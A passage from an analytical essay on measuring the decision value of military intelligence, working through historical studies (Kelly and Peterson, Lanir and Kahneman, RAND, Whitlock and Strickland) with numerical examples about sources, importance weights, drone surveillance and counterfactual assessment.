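Kelly and Peterson applied this thinking to US strategic forces. They picked six Soviet developments that could weaken those forces, including a new anti-aircraft missile, a new attack submarine and an advanced missile defence. In November 1973, their firm ran three workshops to check its preliminary estimates and get reactions. Five analysts from the Defense Intelligence Agency attended the first, two of the agency's collection specialists attended the second, and three senior members of the staff that served the Director of Central Intelligence attended the third.

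For the anti-aircraft missile, the estimates were a 15% chance that the Soviets would begin a major effort in the coming year and an 80% chance that such an effort would succeed. The analysts were 85% confident that US intelligence would detect the missile and convince the decision-makers. This figure combines the quality of the source with the decision-makers' willingness to believe it, which are separate inputs in the minister's problem. The firm's own staff used their experience of defence decisions to supply most of the estimates of what US officials would then do.

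With these inputs, the missile's expected cost to the United States was about $160 million over four or five years. Without one collection system, system A, it rose to about $200 million, so system A was worth about $40 million for this problem.

The participants could agree on Soviet capabilities more easily than on Soviet intentions. Kelly and Peterson therefore varied the chance of a major effort and recalculated the value of four collection systems, in millions of dollars:

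| Chance of a major Soviet effort | System A | System B | System C | System D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30 | 110 | 70 | 140 |
| 15% | 40 | 150 | 90 | 190 |
| 35% | 50 | 220 | 120 | 280 |
| 55% | 70 | 290 | 150 | 370 |

They conclude that large changes in the estimate of Soviet intent do not produce correspondingly large changes in value. The ranking of the four systems supports this, since it is the same in every row. The prices are less robust, because a $60 million system A would be a bad purchase if that estimate were 15% and a good one if it were 55%.

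The participants' doubts centred on the chance of a major effort, but most of each system's value did not depend on it. The model gives fixed probabilities to what officials will do, so each system's value changes in a straight line with that chance. Extending the lines down to zero leaves more than half of the value that each system had at 15%. That remaining value may come from avoiding false alarms that lead to wasted spending, or from detecting a missile that the Soviets built without a major effort. The agency's analysts thought such a missile more feasible than the firm had assumed.

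One analyst also asked why the model considered modifying bombers but not buying more Polaris missiles for submarines. A collection specialist questioned why it allowed for only one decision, though he came round to the approach by the end of the day. The senior staff pointed out that spies would be harder to price than hardware, and that some systems have to be planned years before the threat appears. The list of threats was also going out of date. Kelly and Peterson drew it up in early 1973, and by May 1974 they had to add a note that Soviet work on multiple warheads had become more apparent.

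The participants thought the basic concept was sound, but the analysts among them thought the whole problem was extremely difficult. The workshops showed that experts would supply numbers but could not show whether those numbers were any good. Kelly and Peterson warn against treating the conclusions as completely valid without official estimates and actual cost data.

### An experiment for Israel's foreign minister

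A test from the same period gives a better idea of how good such judgments are. Lanir and Kahneman (2006), in *An Experiment in Decision Analysis in Israel in 1975*, describe a study they carried out for the foreign minister, Yigal Allon. Zvi Lanir ran the ministry's new research and planning centre, and Daniel Kahneman was a psychologist at the Hebrew University. Henry Kissinger was trying to broker an agreement between Israel and Egypt and had passed on the CIA's view that failure would have dire consequences. Allon was sceptical and wanted his own analysis.

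Lanir and Kahneman defined five outcomes of the talks. The talks could succeed, the United States could abandon them early without blaming anyone, or they could fail for one of three reasons: Egypt's demands on issues between Egypt and Israel, Egypt's demands on behalf of other Arab states, or Israeli rigidity. Lanir and Kahneman also listed 22 critical events, such as all-out war with Syria, a change of regime in Jordan and the loss of oil supplies from Iran. Each event had to pass a "clairvoyance test", which required a definition clear enough for a clairvoyant to say whether the event would happen.

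Nineteen people judged how likely these events were before the end of 1975 under the different outcomes of the talks. They were intelligence analysts from the ministry, mid-level officials from other parts of the ministry, and academic experts. Graduate students trained by Kahneman conducted the interviews over two working days, and each interview lasted three hours on average. The final report was ready three or four days later and was less than 2,000 words long. On average, the respondents thought the outcome of the talks would make no difference to 12 of the events, while seven depended on whether the talks succeeded and three on how they failed. The intelligence analysts had access to secret material, but their answers did not differ systematically from those of the others.

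The experiment collected no utilities, because Kahneman thought it completely unrealistic to get them from leaders making strategic political and military decisions. It could therefore show whether experts can supply probabilities and whether officials will use them, but it could not estimate the value of the information.

The officials had little use for the probabilities. When the ministry's director-general saw that failed talks would make war with Syria 10 percentage points more likely, he said, "10 percent increase? That is a small difference." Lanir and Kahneman call this shocking to a decision analyst, since a tenth of the harm of an all-out war is still enormous. In the minister's problem from earlier, ten points of probability account for an expected loss of 3, which is more than the cost of mobilising. Allon politely called the probabilities interesting, but he valued the report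 for a few judgments and arguments that surprised him and made him think harder.

Decades later, Lanir and Kahneman looked at the numbers again and found a deeper problem. They had always known that the probabilities were implausibly close to 50%. But the respondents had also said that failure of the talks would make war more likely without affecting the chance of regime change in Jordan or Saudi Arabia, and a war would surely have made fragile regimes more likely to fall. Lanir and Kahneman concluded that the respondents had judged whether the outcome of the talks would directly cause each event, which is an easier question than how probable the event would be given that outcome.

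The pattern fits that explanation, but the missing effect may have been small. If a war made a regime 30 percentage points more likely to fall, a 10-point rise in the chance of war would make the regime only three points more likely to fall. Some respondents may have seen the connection and thought it too weak to mention.

The calculation needs conditional probabilities whenever the decision-maker's own action can change the state, as in a negotiation. One way to obtain them is to split the judgment into steps, as the handbook did for Cyprus. An interviewer could ask for the chance of war if the talks fail, then for the chance of a coup with and without a war, and combine the answers herself.

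That would not stop the drift towards 50%. Lanir and Kahneman still think flawed probabilities can be useful to a leader who watches for unexpected changes in them. Flawed probabilities do more harm in the value-of-information calculation because it compares a probability with a threshold. The minister should mobilise at any probability above 6.7%, so if analysts report 40% when the evidence supports 5%, she will mobilise when she should not.

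### Likelihoods and the record behind them

Analysts can try to estimate likelihoods directly. In early 1974, analysts at the Defense Intelligence Agency produced weekly forecasts of whether North Vietnam would launch a countrywide offensive within 90 days. For each piece of evidence they gave a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence would be if an offensive were coming than if it were not. Kelly and Peterson compared this work with an experiment at another agency and concluded that analysts need to see the odds that their ratios produce. Without that feedback, some analysts had given ratios that raised the odds of the hypothesis when they meant to lower them.

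An agency can instead estimate these rates by counting past cases. To estimate a source's hit rate, it needs a set of past attacks and a record of whether the source warned of each one. To estimate the false-alarm rate, it needs the same record for occasions when no attack came. In both cases someone has to find out afterwards what was true. The method therefore requires answers to many earlier questions like today's, though not the answer to today's question itself.

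For some equipment, that is easy to arrange. A navy can find out how often friendly aircraft send the right IFF reply by querying aircraft it knows are its own. It is much harder for a source that reports on whether a government intends to attack. Suppose an agency has records of 20 attacks, and the source warned of 16 of them. The estimated hit rate is 0.8, with a 95% margin of error of roughly 0.18 either way. In the minister's problem, this gives the source's value of 1.06 a margin of about 0.5 either way. If one occasion in ten brings an attack, the agency would need about 200 occasions to collect even those 20 cases, and the source would have to stay equally accurate throughout.

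Agencies keep a rough record of how good their sources are. Under the Admiralty Code, which defence and security organisations have used since the 1940s, an officer grades each source from A to F for reliability and grades the information separately for credibility. The encyclopedia entry *Intelligence source and information reliability* reproduces the US Army's definitions, which describe the grades in words and give no rates of accuracy. An A source has a "history of complete reliability" and a B source a history of "mostly valid information". C and D sources have both "provided valid information in the past", and they differ in whether the doubts about them are significant.

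To find out whether B sources really have better hit and false-alarm rates than C sources, someone would have to compare graded reports with what turned out to be true. Research on how people read the grades cannot replace that comparison. Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025) showed 74 intelligence analysts and 175 non-experts information with different grades and asked how accurate, informative, trustworthy and useful it seemed, which measures what the grades mean to their readers.

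Even precise grades would record the wrong quantity. A "history of valid information" is most naturally read as the share of a source's reports that proved correct, which doesn't count the attacks it missed. In the minister's problem, the weak source has a hit rate of 0.4, and 31% of its warnings are correct, compared with 27% for the source that never misses an attack. An officer grading them on their warnings would prefer the weak source, even though it is worth 0 to the minister and the other is worth 1.26.

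The share of warnings that prove correct also depends on how likely an attack is where the source works. For the 0.8 source, it is 47% when the chance of attack is 10% and 89% when the chance is 50%, although the source itself is no better. To turn a source's history into likelihoods, an agency would have to log every occasion on which the source could have warned, including the times it stayed silent, and later record whether an attack occurred each time.

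## What do agencies score when they cannot model the decision?

An agency has to divide a budget among its satellites and aircraft even when it cannot name the decisions they will serve. It can score each source or report on something easier to judge, such as how important the subject is or how reliable the source has been. In several schemes, this score is called "value". To test how close such a score comes to decision value, one can ask whether a report that changes no decision could still score highly.

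### Importance weights

Barclay and colleagues, whose handbook supplied the Cyprus case, offer the value diagram for these situations. Their example comes from an analysis meant to cut spending on reconnaissance aircraft while losing as little valuable information as possible. The diagram starts with the value of all the intelligence being collected, set at 1, and divides it by region, threat, target, collection discipline and platform. Experts give each branch an importance weight, and the weights at each fork add up to one. One path runs as follows:

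| Branch | Share of the branch before it |
|---|---|
| Region B | 0.30 |
| Tactical threats | 0.20 |
| Naval forces | 0.10 |
| Photography | 0.80 |
| Airborne platforms | 0.90 |
| Aircraft A | 0.50 |

Multiplying the weights gives 0.30 × 0.20 × 0.10 × 0.80 × 0.90 × 0.50 = 0.00216, so aircraft A's photographs of naval forces in region B account for about 0.2% of all value. Summed over all its paths, aircraft A accounted for 12%. All the aircraft together accounted for 30%, and non-airborne sources for the other 70%.

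A report that changes no decision can easily score highly here, because officials assign weights to subjects without having to say what a reader would do differently. In the example of the minister deciding whether to mobilise, most officials would probably give warning of an attack more weight if the chance of attack rose from 10% to 50%. But that rise reduces the value of the source with a hit rate of 0.8 from 1.06 to 0, because the minister would then mobilise whatever it reported.

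The percentages also don't show what an agency would lose by cutting a source, which is what the budget-cutters needed to know. Suppose the chance of attack is back at 10% and the minister has two such sources whose errors are independent. Together they are worth 1.35 to her, so splitting the credit equally gives each about 0.67. But one source alone is worth 1.06, so she would lose only 0.29 by cutting the other.

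With the two weak sources, which each catch 40% of attacks, equal credit instead understates the loss from cutting one. One source alone is worth 0, but the pair is worth 0.45, because silence from both lowers the chance of attack to 4.7%, which is low enough for her to stand down. Equal credit would give each source about 0.23, but cutting either would lose the whole 0.45.

Getting the weights is also difficult. Barclay and colleagues describe three ways to ask an expert for them. She can divide 100 points among the branches, give the most important branch 100 and score the others against it, or state how many times more important one branch is than another. The three methods should give the same weights but usually don't, and nobody had established which was the most accurate. The first two tend to produce weights that are too even, because experts dislike giving very small numbers. If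 an expert dividing 100 points gives at least one to each of 50 minor countries, those countries get at least half the total.

Ratios produce more extreme weights, and errors in them multiply. Suppose an expert rates platform 1 three times as important as its rival when the true ratio is two, and country A five times as important as its neighbour when the true ratio is four. Platform 1's work on country A then looks 15 times as important as the rival's work on the neighbour, when it should look eight times as important. The larger item's share of the total rises from 53% to 62.5%, while the smaller item's share falls from 6.7% to 4.2%. That is a loss of more than a third for the smaller item, and small items are the most likely to be cut.

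Errors in the weights can compound more on longer paths. If all six weights on aircraft A's path were 20% too high, the product would be about three times its correct value, although errors in different directions would partly cancel.

### From scores to budgets

The simplest way to use the scores is to spend in proportion to them, so that a source with 28% of the value gets 28% of the money. Another way is to fund sources in order of value until the money runs out. Barclay and colleagues point out that both rules assume information costs the same from every source, which is practically never true. If aircraft A delivered 12% of the value for 4% of the budget, spending in proportion would triple its funding, even if extra flights found nothing new.

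Their preferred rule is to rank sources by value per dollar and buy from the top. This can miss the best combination when each source must be bought whole or not at all, so they suggest integer programming, a mathematical method for finding the best set of whole items within a budget.

Barclay and colleagues' advice goes wrong when the agency must also choose how much of each source to buy. They recommend spending on every source until its total value divided by its total cost has fallen to the same level. But each extra dollar spent on a source usually adds less value than the one before, so the agency should equalize the value of the last dollar spent on each source.

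The difference can be large. Suppose the first $1 million spent on photographic flights yields 10 units of value and each further million yields 1, while every million spent on intercepting communications yields 4. With $4 million to spend, the handbook's rule puts $3 million into flights, where the average has dropped to 4 units per million, and $1 million into intercepts. That split yields 16 units, while putting $1 million into flights and $3 million into intercepts would yield 22.

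### Reliability, credibility and age

The US Army Research Laboratory has tried to score individual reports, whereas a value diagram scores whole collection systems. In *Knowledge Elicitation to Prototype the Value of Information*, Hanratty, Heilman and colleagues describe a program that gives each report a number from 0 to 10, which they call its "value of information". They cite figures of about 18,000 reports an hour for an Army company and 170,000 for a brigade, so analysts need some way to decide what to read first.

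The program starts from the Admiralty Code's grades for reliability and credibility. *Utilizing Type-2 Fuzzy Sets as an Alternative Approach for Valuing Military Information* (Hanratty and Hammell, 2019) points out that military doctrine requires these grades but gives no guidance on how to combine them. The researchers added the age of the report and the tempo of the operation, since recent information matters more to a unit that must act within minutes than to one planning months ahead.

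Three intelligence analysts supplied the initial rules by answering two surveys. In one, they rated each of the 25 combinations of reliability and credibility from 1 to 9 for how applicable it was to military missions. Information graded "possibly true" from a fully reliable source averaged 7. In the other survey, they gave each combination of applicability and age a value from 0 to 10, with separate tables for fast, moderate and slow operations.

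The program applies these rules with fuzzy logic, so a report can belong partly to one category and partly to the next. If the rules gave a score of 8 for "probably true" and 7 for "possibly true", a report halfway between them would score 7.5. The first table turns the two grades into an applicability score, and the second combines that score with the report's age to produce the final value.

The analysts often disagreed before they settled on the rules. Hanratty and Hammell report that ratings of the same combination could be as far apart as 1, 3 and 5. Hanratty and Hammell tried to represent this disagreement by blurring the edges of the categories by 12.5% either way. The final scores moved by 0.1 to 0.4 points across nine test cases, which is small compared with the differences among the analysts.

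Hanratty and colleagues say that the experts found the prototype's output consistent with their expectations, and that no existing system was available for comparison. *Determining the perceived value of information when combining supporting and conflicting data* (Hanratty, Heilman and colleagues, 2017) describes a later experiment that compared the model's scores with experts' perceptions of value. Agreement in such tests shows that the program reproduces expert opinion, but the experts could share a mistaken idea of what helps a commander.

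The grades could mislead in this way because information gets the top credibility grade when other independent sources have confirmed it, and confirmed information is often the least likely to change a decision. Suppose one of the minister's 0.8 sources has already warned of an attack. A second warning would raise the probability from 47% to 88%, and silence from the second source would lower it only to 16%. She mobilises in either case, so the second report is worth nothing to her, even though it would get an excellent credibility grade.

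Now suppose the first source is silent and the second gives a warning. The probability of attack rises from 2.4% to 16%, and the minister should mobilise when she would otherwise have stood down. Acting on the warning saves her an expected 2.9. But an officer grading the warning would mark it down because it conflicts with other information.

The grades can still help with sorting, since most unconfirmed, implausible reports from unreliable sources probably belong at the bottom of the pile. But a program that sorts only by grade could rank the one report that should change the commander's mind below many that repeat what the commander already believes.

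### Linking a commander's objectives to a sensor

Once aircraft are flying, a target may appear that is visible for only a few minutes. The officer deciding whether to divert an aircraft has a list of planned collection tasks in order of priority, but the list doesn't show how much more important one task is than another, so the officer can't tell what diverting the aircraft would give up. Rhodes, Hagen and Westergren (2007) addressed this problem in *A Strategies-to-Tasks Framework for Planning and Executing Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance*, a report from RAND, a US research organisation that does much of its work for the Air Force. They proposed tying every task to the commander's objectives and giving it a relative utility.

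The research brief *New Tools Can Make Intelligence Collection More Responsive to Time-Sensitive Targets* (2007) traces a chain from a strategic objective to particular sensors. The strategic objective is to protect US forces. One operational objective under it is to monitor activity involving weapons of mass destruction, and one task under that is to observe suspected storage sites. Sensors for this task include radar that follows traffic around a site and infrared cameras that detect the movement of chemical weapons.

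The scheme also includes the chance that collection will succeed, given weather and enemy concealment. Suppose a storage site has a utility of 10 and a passing convoy a utility of 6. If cloud leaves a 30% chance of a usable picture of the site and the convoy is 80% likely to be visible, the expected utilities are 3 and 4.8. The officer should send the aircraft after the convoy, even though the site ranks higher on importance alone.

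This approach is closer to decision theory than the Army's program because it weights importance by probability. But it assigns utility to getting the picture, whereas the minister's problem assigned it to what happened after she acted. A useless report can therefore score highly here too. If a commander has already decided to guard the storage site whatever the pictures show, the task still has a utility of 10 unless someone notices and lowers the number.

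According to the Air & Space Forces Association's *Making Better Use of ISR*, RAND later recommended checking results by testing collection plans in simulated combat and then assessing how well the systems had met the commander's objectives. The simulation could expose a plan that misses fleeting targets, but the assessment would reflect decision value only as far as the objectives did, because an aircraft can fully meet an objective to "monitor" a site without giving anyone a reason to act differently.

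### Value late in the intelligence cycle

In *Quantitative Approaches to Representing the Value of Information within the Intelligence Cycle*, Smith, Scherer and colleagues (2015) asked whether existing theories could do better. The researchers, from the University of Virginia, an Army analysis centre and the consulting firm KaDSci, found three approaches inadequate for national security intelligence.

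Information theory, they argue, deals with transmitting messages and does not assign them a value. It measures in bits how much a signal reduces uncertainty, and the minister's problem shows why that is a poor guide to worth. When the chance of attack is 10%, the 0.8 source provides about 0.16 bits on average and is worth 1.06. When the chance is 50%, it provides about 0.40 bits but is worth nothing, because the uncertainty it removes does not affect her choice.

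They also reject information economics, which values information by its market price. Intelligence written for one government has no open market, and much of it would lose its value if an opponent could buy a copy.

Their objections to decision analysis are more practical. They accept that it can value both perfect and imperfect information, and that it can use utilities instead of money. But decision-makers in the intelligence community have had difficulty agreeing on how to value their objectives. It is also hard to find out how decision-makers use intelligence, so a measure based on decisions may include the effects of other inputs.

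The last objection is strong against estimates of realised value, because an official may make a good choice for reasons unrelated to the report. It is weaker against expected value, because the calculation compares the same decision with and without the signal and holds everything else fixed. Disagreement over objectives is harder to avoid, but importance weights have the same problem, since someone still has to decide, for example, that region A matters twice as much as region C.

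Smith and colleagues propose supplementing existing measures with others taken near the end of the intelligence cycle, which runs from a request for information through collection and analysis to delivery. A collection manager may never learn what a president did with an assessment, but she can find out which reports the analysts used to write it.

Smith's (2013) doctoral dissertation, *Stepping Back from the Trees to See the Forest*, gives an idea of what such a measure could look like. Smith values a document by its position in a network of documents. One model for this is the citation network, in which each document links to those it cites. Another is PageRank, Google's method of ranking web pages, which scores a page highly if other high-scoring pages link to it. A field report cited in one major estimate could then outrank a report cited in several minor ones. Smith also connects separate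 networks through the items they have in common. Smith, Scherer and Todd (2016) later published a version of this work as a journal article under the same title.

Smith presents these measures as objective, and they do spare experts from guessing at importance, but they still depend on what analysts choose to cite. If many analysts believed a fabricated report, it would score very well, and its score would keep rising as new assessments cited the old ones.

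Influence on an analysis also does not guarantee influence on a decision. The reports behind the 1990 estimate on Yugoslavia would presumably rank highly in such a network, although officials made little use of the estimate. The measure is more useful for sources that score low. If no analyst used a source's reports, and the reports did not go directly to decision-makers either, the source is unlikely to have improved any decision.

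### The case for explicit scores

The best argument for all these scores is that agencies have to set priorities anyway, and people can challenge a written number. A commander who sees that region A has twice the weight of region C can object more easily than one whose collection plan rests on priorities that exist only in the planners' heads. A common scale also lets an officer compare a planned task with a sudden request in the few minutes available. Rhodes and colleagues claim this advantage for their scale.

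A rough score is often better than what agencies would realistically do instead. Tingstad, Goldfeld and colleagues (2021) found in *Assessing the Value of Intelligence Collected by U.S. Air Force Airborne Intelligence* that many Air Force organisations did not regularly assess their airborne ISR, and that those that did concentrated on quantities such as hours of surveillance. A tally of hours counts an hour over an important target the same as an hour over an empty road, whereas even crude weights would distinguish the two.

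A common scale makes the numbers comparable only if the people who set them mean the same thing by importance. If one expert rates a region by how dangerous it is and another by how much US policy towards it could still change, their weights shouldn't be combined in the same diagram. The second expert's rating is closer to a measure of decision value. Someone who rated the Cyprus evacuation that way would give no weight to distinguishing medium activity from low, because the distinction made no difference to the commander's choice.

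Setting weights this way takes some knowledge of the decisions, but much less than building a full decision tree does. An agency could check its weights by running the full calculation for the few decisions it can model, then comparing the resulting ranking of sources with the one its weights produce. Where the rankings differ, it would know which weights to question first.

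## Can the value of intelligence be measured after the event?

Importance weights and decision trees both rest on judgments that people make in advance. After an operation, an agency also knows what its sources reported, what officials did and often what the enemy did. The realised value of a report is the difference between the actual outcome and the outcome that would have occurred without it. The agency can observe only the actual outcome, so it has to estimate the counterfactual, and a mistake in that estimate can make the valuation wrong however good the data are.

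The minister's source catches 80% of attacks and raises a false alarm on 10% of quiet days. A reviewer has a perfect record of every warning, silence and attack, but nobody wrote down what she would have done without the source. In fact, she would have mobilised every time, so the source saves her an average of 1.06 per occasion. If the reviewer assumes that she would have stood down, he calculates an average saving of 2.06 from the same record. He also credits the warnings, although the actual savings came from the silences.

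The reviewer also has to ask whether another source would have supplied the same information. If the minister has two such sources with independent errors, values each as though it were the only one, and adds the two values, he gets 2.12, which is more than perfect information would be worth. The pair is actually worth 1.35.

Even with the right counterfactual, a short record can mislead. The minister's source misses an attack on only one occasion in fifty, so there is an 82% chance of no misses in ten occasions. The source would then appear to save her about 1.65 each time. The reviewer would need about 270 occasions to estimate the average saving to within 0.5.

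### Matching intelligence with operations in Iraq and Afghanistan

An army at war carries out thousands of similar operations and keeps records of them, whereas no government faces 270 possible invasions. In *Assessing the Value of Intelligence*, Whitlock and Strickland describe five case studies of US military intelligence from 2006 to 2010, drawn from about 100 assessments by their teams. They created the method, sold assessments to the Pentagon and were partners in IBM's consulting arm when they wrote, so they are not neutral. The full studies are classified, so outsiders cannot check the results.

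| Study | Intelligence records | What the team compared them with |
|---|---|---|
| Predator drones, 2006 | Data on where and when the drones' cameras were pointing | Reports of insurgent attacks and US operations |
| Special-operations raids, 2007 | Names and locations from 13 kinds of intelligence | About 2,500 raids on al-Qaeda in Iraq |
| Video for conventional forces, 2007 | Camera data, grouped into separate tasks | Activities that ground units reported |
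| Rocket and mortar attacks in Baghdad, 2008 | Logs from drones and from radars that locate launches | Strikes on the launch teams |
| Radar that detects moving vehicles, 2008–2010 | Requests for collection, and the vehicle tracks that the radar produced | Follow-up by sharper sensors |

The Predator study began as a question about how many drones to buy. The Air Force had seven Predator systems, each with four aircraft, and planned to expand to 21 systems. Planners assumed that each system kept one camera over the battlefield around the clock, but the camera data showed that each system delivered much less because of a limitation in the ground equipment. The consultants' model suggested that 13 to 17 systems could meet the growing demand for video with changes to that equipment and to target priorities. This finding about supply was useful, but it didn't show what an hour of video was worth,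 and the consultants began to doubt that hours were the right measure. Almost at once, special forces in the war zones asked for the equivalent of 30 Predator systems for their own use.

To assess that request, the next study ranked 13 kinds of intelligence by how much they contributed to finding a target, fixing his position and carrying out the raid. The team plotted each raid and checked which sources had produced a location within 100 metres of it, then repeated the test with distances of up to 500 metres. It also extracted the names and places that detainees had given and traced which of them became later targets. Video ranked first in every phase, including finding, which was a surprise. Satellites and the radar that detects moving vehicles contributed only modestly, although the Pentagon's strategy relied heavily on the radar.

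### Why a match is not yet value

A ranking like this shows which sources were present when raids happened. Commanders decide where to send their drones, and they probably send them to the targets they already know most about. Those raids would have gone better than average without any video. Suppose that raids based on strong leads succeed 80% of the time and raids based on weak leads 30% of the time, and that video makes no difference to either:

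| | Raids with video | Successes | Raids without video | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong leads | 90 | 72 | 10 | 8 |
| Weak leads | 10 | 3 | 90 | 27 |
| All raids | 100 | 75 | 100 | 35 |

In a hypothetical set of raids, those with video succeed 75% of the time and those without it 35% of the time, but cancelling every video flight would not reduce the number of successes. Video is simply used more often on raids with strong leads, which are more likely to succeed anyway. An analyst could see this by comparing raids with equally strong leads. Real data may not allow that comparison, because the commander often knows how strong a lead is but the database does not record it.

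Another weakness of matching by location is that some matches happen by chance. A source that produces a great many locations in a crowded city will have some near almost any raid. Widening the circle from 100 to 500 metres makes its area 25 times as large, which adds accidental matches along with genuine ones. The unclassified account doesn't report the obvious check, which is to count how many matches each source gets with randomly chosen places.

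The special forces' own catalogue gave some indication of which source had prompted each raid. That would have been the best evidence about what the commander would have done without that source, but Whitlock and Strickland say the entries were too sketchy to support findings. The study was also built around raids that took place. If a drone's video showed children in a house and the commander called off the raid, the video may have been worth a great deal, but a catalogue of raids would not include the cancelled one.

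A failure to match is easier to interpret. In the study of conventional forces, the team counted a new task whenever a camera's aim shifted far enough within a minute. Special forces used video for a few long watches over particular targets, while conventional forces used it for many short tasks over wide areas, such as flying along a road to look for bombs. People on the ground found the overwhelming majority of the bombs that the army cleared, and hardly any were found using video. Video therefore could not have been worth much as a way of finding bombs, regardless of what would have happened without it. It could still have had some value if drones overhead deterred insurgents from planting bombs.

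The consultants went further and argued that aircraft protect troops best by supporting attacks on insurgent networks. They pointed to the much higher success rate of special forces' offensive operations and to a strong connection between the amount of surveillance and the results. The evidence for this is weaker, because special forces differ from conventional units in training and in how they choose targets, and either difference could produce the same pattern.

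### Armed drones and a radar with many false leads

In March 2008 Shia militias in Sadr City, a dense district of Baghdad, began firing rockets and mortars at the Green Zone, which housed the US embassy and military headquarters. The logs showed that radars tracking the incoming fire usually located the launch teams, and attack helicopters usually struck them. Drones often kept a target in view until the helicopters could act, but they seldom fired, partly because they flew above other aircraft and someone had to clear the airspace beneath them first. US commanders had expected an assessment of the response to highlight their armed drones, and the consultants had started from the same hypothesis.

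Videos of successful drone strikes had given commanders a different impression. Weapons also take up weight that a drone could use for fuel or better sensors, so the consultants recommended more emphasis on drones built purely for surveillance. That advice depends on what else is available to strike a target. Over Sadr City, an area of four kilometres by five, US forces had massed enough radars and helicopters that someone else could usually take the shot. Whitlock and Strickland acknowledge that the rest of Iraq was different and the same response would not have worked well across the country. An armed drone might be worth much more in a place with no helicopters nearby, even if it fired just as rarely.

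The radar for detecting moving vehicles had worked well against Iraqi armoured columns in 1991, and by 2008 the Pentagon faced large decisions about upgrading it. The consultants found that about 30% of the requests for it duplicated others. One regional command in Afghanistan had well over 1,000 requests on file, but little more than 100 of them suited the radar. The command received more collection with the shorter list.

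Operators also asked another sensor to take a closer look at about 20% of the radar's tracks, which confirmed suspicious activity in only 10% of those cases. Whitlock and Strickland treat the other 90% as evidence of the radar's severe limitations against insurgents, but a lead that is wrong nine times in ten can still be worth following. In the minister's problem, a 10% chance of attack is enough to justify mobilising. Here, a closer look is worthwhile if catching a real insurgent is worth more than ten times what the second sensor would have achieved elsewhere in the same time. The radar's contribution also depends on how often that sensor finds something suspicious when nobody directs it. If it does so 1% of the time, the radar makes each look ten times as productive, but if it does so 10% of the time, the radar adds nothing.

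In April 2009, Defense Secretary Robert Gates announced a budget that shifted money towards fighting insurgents and terrorists and made substantial changes to intelligence. When a reporter asked what analysis lay behind it, General James Cartwright, one of the assessments' sponsors, replied that operations research on surveillance systems had made this budget "as quantitative as ever I have seen". Whitlock and Strickland add that the special-operations study arrived in time for budget decisions, but they do not tie any particular purchase or cut to any one study. Gates might have made the same changes without their work, so the counterfactual problem applies to it too.

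### RAND's method for the Air Force

A decade later, the Air Force asked RAND what its Predator and Reaper drones were worth to operations in the Middle East and Central Asia. Tingstad and colleagues, who finished the work in 2017, concluded that the Air Force first needed a consistent way to answer such questions. Their method starts with the decision the assessment will inform, such as whether to move a drone from one region to another, and then collects evidence of benefit and cost.

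To assess the benefit, analysts judge whether the information was relevant and whether it enabled a commander to decide. One suggested scale for relevance runs from "none", for something already known and confirmed, to "high", for something new that includes every critical detail. To judge whether the information enabled a decision, analysts use indicators that depend on the aircraft's role. For targeting, they might record how long it takes to find an important target again after losing track of him, and for warning, the share of warning signs checked in time.

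To measure cost, the analyst records the aircraft, sensors and staff used, and what they were used for. Tingstad and colleagues divide the possible uses into five levels of detail, from broad roles such as targeting to tasks so specific that the analyst can say whether the aircraft did them.

These indicators come closer to measuring decision value than a count of flying hours does, and they give credit for a justified decision not to strike. Like weighted scores, however, they can give credit for new and complete information that leaves a commander's choice unchanged. A commander can also feel able to decide and then decide badly. Tingstad and colleagues recognise that such measures only approximate the quality of a decision.

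The method works best for estimating what is lost when aircraft are moved. In one invented example, a drone crew watching a low-priority target sees a chance to identify a senior insurgent but needs a second drone. The manager can take one of the two watching the top-priority target or one of the two watching a training camp. The top-priority target rarely leaves his house at night, so the remaining drone can probably keep track of him. Two drones could later restore the lost progress in four hours, compared with 18 hours at the camp, so the manager should borrow the drone from the top-priority target. Ranking the targets by importance would have led the manager to take it from the camp, because the ranking does not account for how much of the work would survive with one drone fewer.

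### The missing flights

Tingstad and colleagues suggest comparing similar operations with and without surveillance, holding constant other influences such as tactics and the pace of fighting. This gives a fair estimate only if the reasons some operations got aircraft were unrelated to their chances of success. Assigning aircraft at random would ensure that, as in trials that give an AI tool to some users and not others, but a commander is unlikely to accept random assignment before a raid.

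Drone breakdowns could be nearly random. If an engine fault grounds a drone assigned to a raid, the fault has nothing to do with how good the lead was, so an analyst could compare raids that lost their drone this way with raids that kept it. Cloud cover is less suitable because it may also hinder the helicopters that carry the troops.

The Air Force's main database of surveillance flights would have been little help with such a comparison. According to Tingstad and colleagues, it did not record planned flights that never took off, so it left out the cases an analyst would need most. Staff also typed in the data by hand, which led to errors such as landing times earlier than take-off times. In one organisation, staff spent 300 hours documenting one month of flights and still could not establish the outcome of a significant fraction of them.

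### Running the operation again in a simulation

In a simulation, the analyst can run the same operation with and without an aircraft, and always knows the true situation. Tingstad and colleagues simulated a compound containing one wanted insurgent, 20 other insurgents and 20 civilians, who moved between buildings at random. Drones circled overhead, and the rules allowed a strike only when the wanted man seemed to be in a building with no civilians. In clear weather, 56% of strikes hit him without endangering civilians when one drone was watching, compared with 83% for two drones and 93% for three.

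Each extra drone seems to add less than the one before, but that is a statement about success rates. To get decision value we also need to know how bad a failed strike is. Let a clean strike be worth 1 and holding fire be worth 0, and treat all failures alike. The commander strikes only if the expected value is positive:

| Drones | Clean strikes | Value per opportunity if a failure costs 1 | Value per opportunity if a failure costs 4 |
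|---|---|---|---|
| One | 56% | 0.12 | 0 |
| Two | 83% | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| Three | 93% | 0.86 | 0.65 |

If the loss from a failure is 1, the second drone adds 0.54 and the third adds 0.20. If the loss is 4, the second adds only 0.15 and the third adds 0.50, because two drones barely make a strike worth the risk. A planner who looked only at success rates would stop at two drones in the second case, where the third is most valuable.

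The simulation also showed that the wait for a chance to strike is a bad indicator of the quality of surveillance. The wait depended mainly on when people happened to move. Rewarding an agency for speed would also have rewarded some mistakes, because poor information could shorten the wait by leading to a premature strike in the false belief that the man was alone.

A simulation cannot provide evidence that its assumptions are true. In this one, for example, Tingstad and colleagues assumed that a camera with a clear view could tell civilians apart from one another and from insurgents 95% of the time. They designed the compound as an illustration, so the percentages are not estimates of what drones achieved in any war.

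### The price of American phone records

The same problem arises in public reviews of surveillance programmes, which have fewer events to count. From 2015 to 2019, the US National Security Agency (NSA) obtained call records from telephone companies under the USA Freedom Act. The records showed the phone numbers, date, time and length of each call, but not what was said. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, reviewed the programme in a report made public in February 2020.

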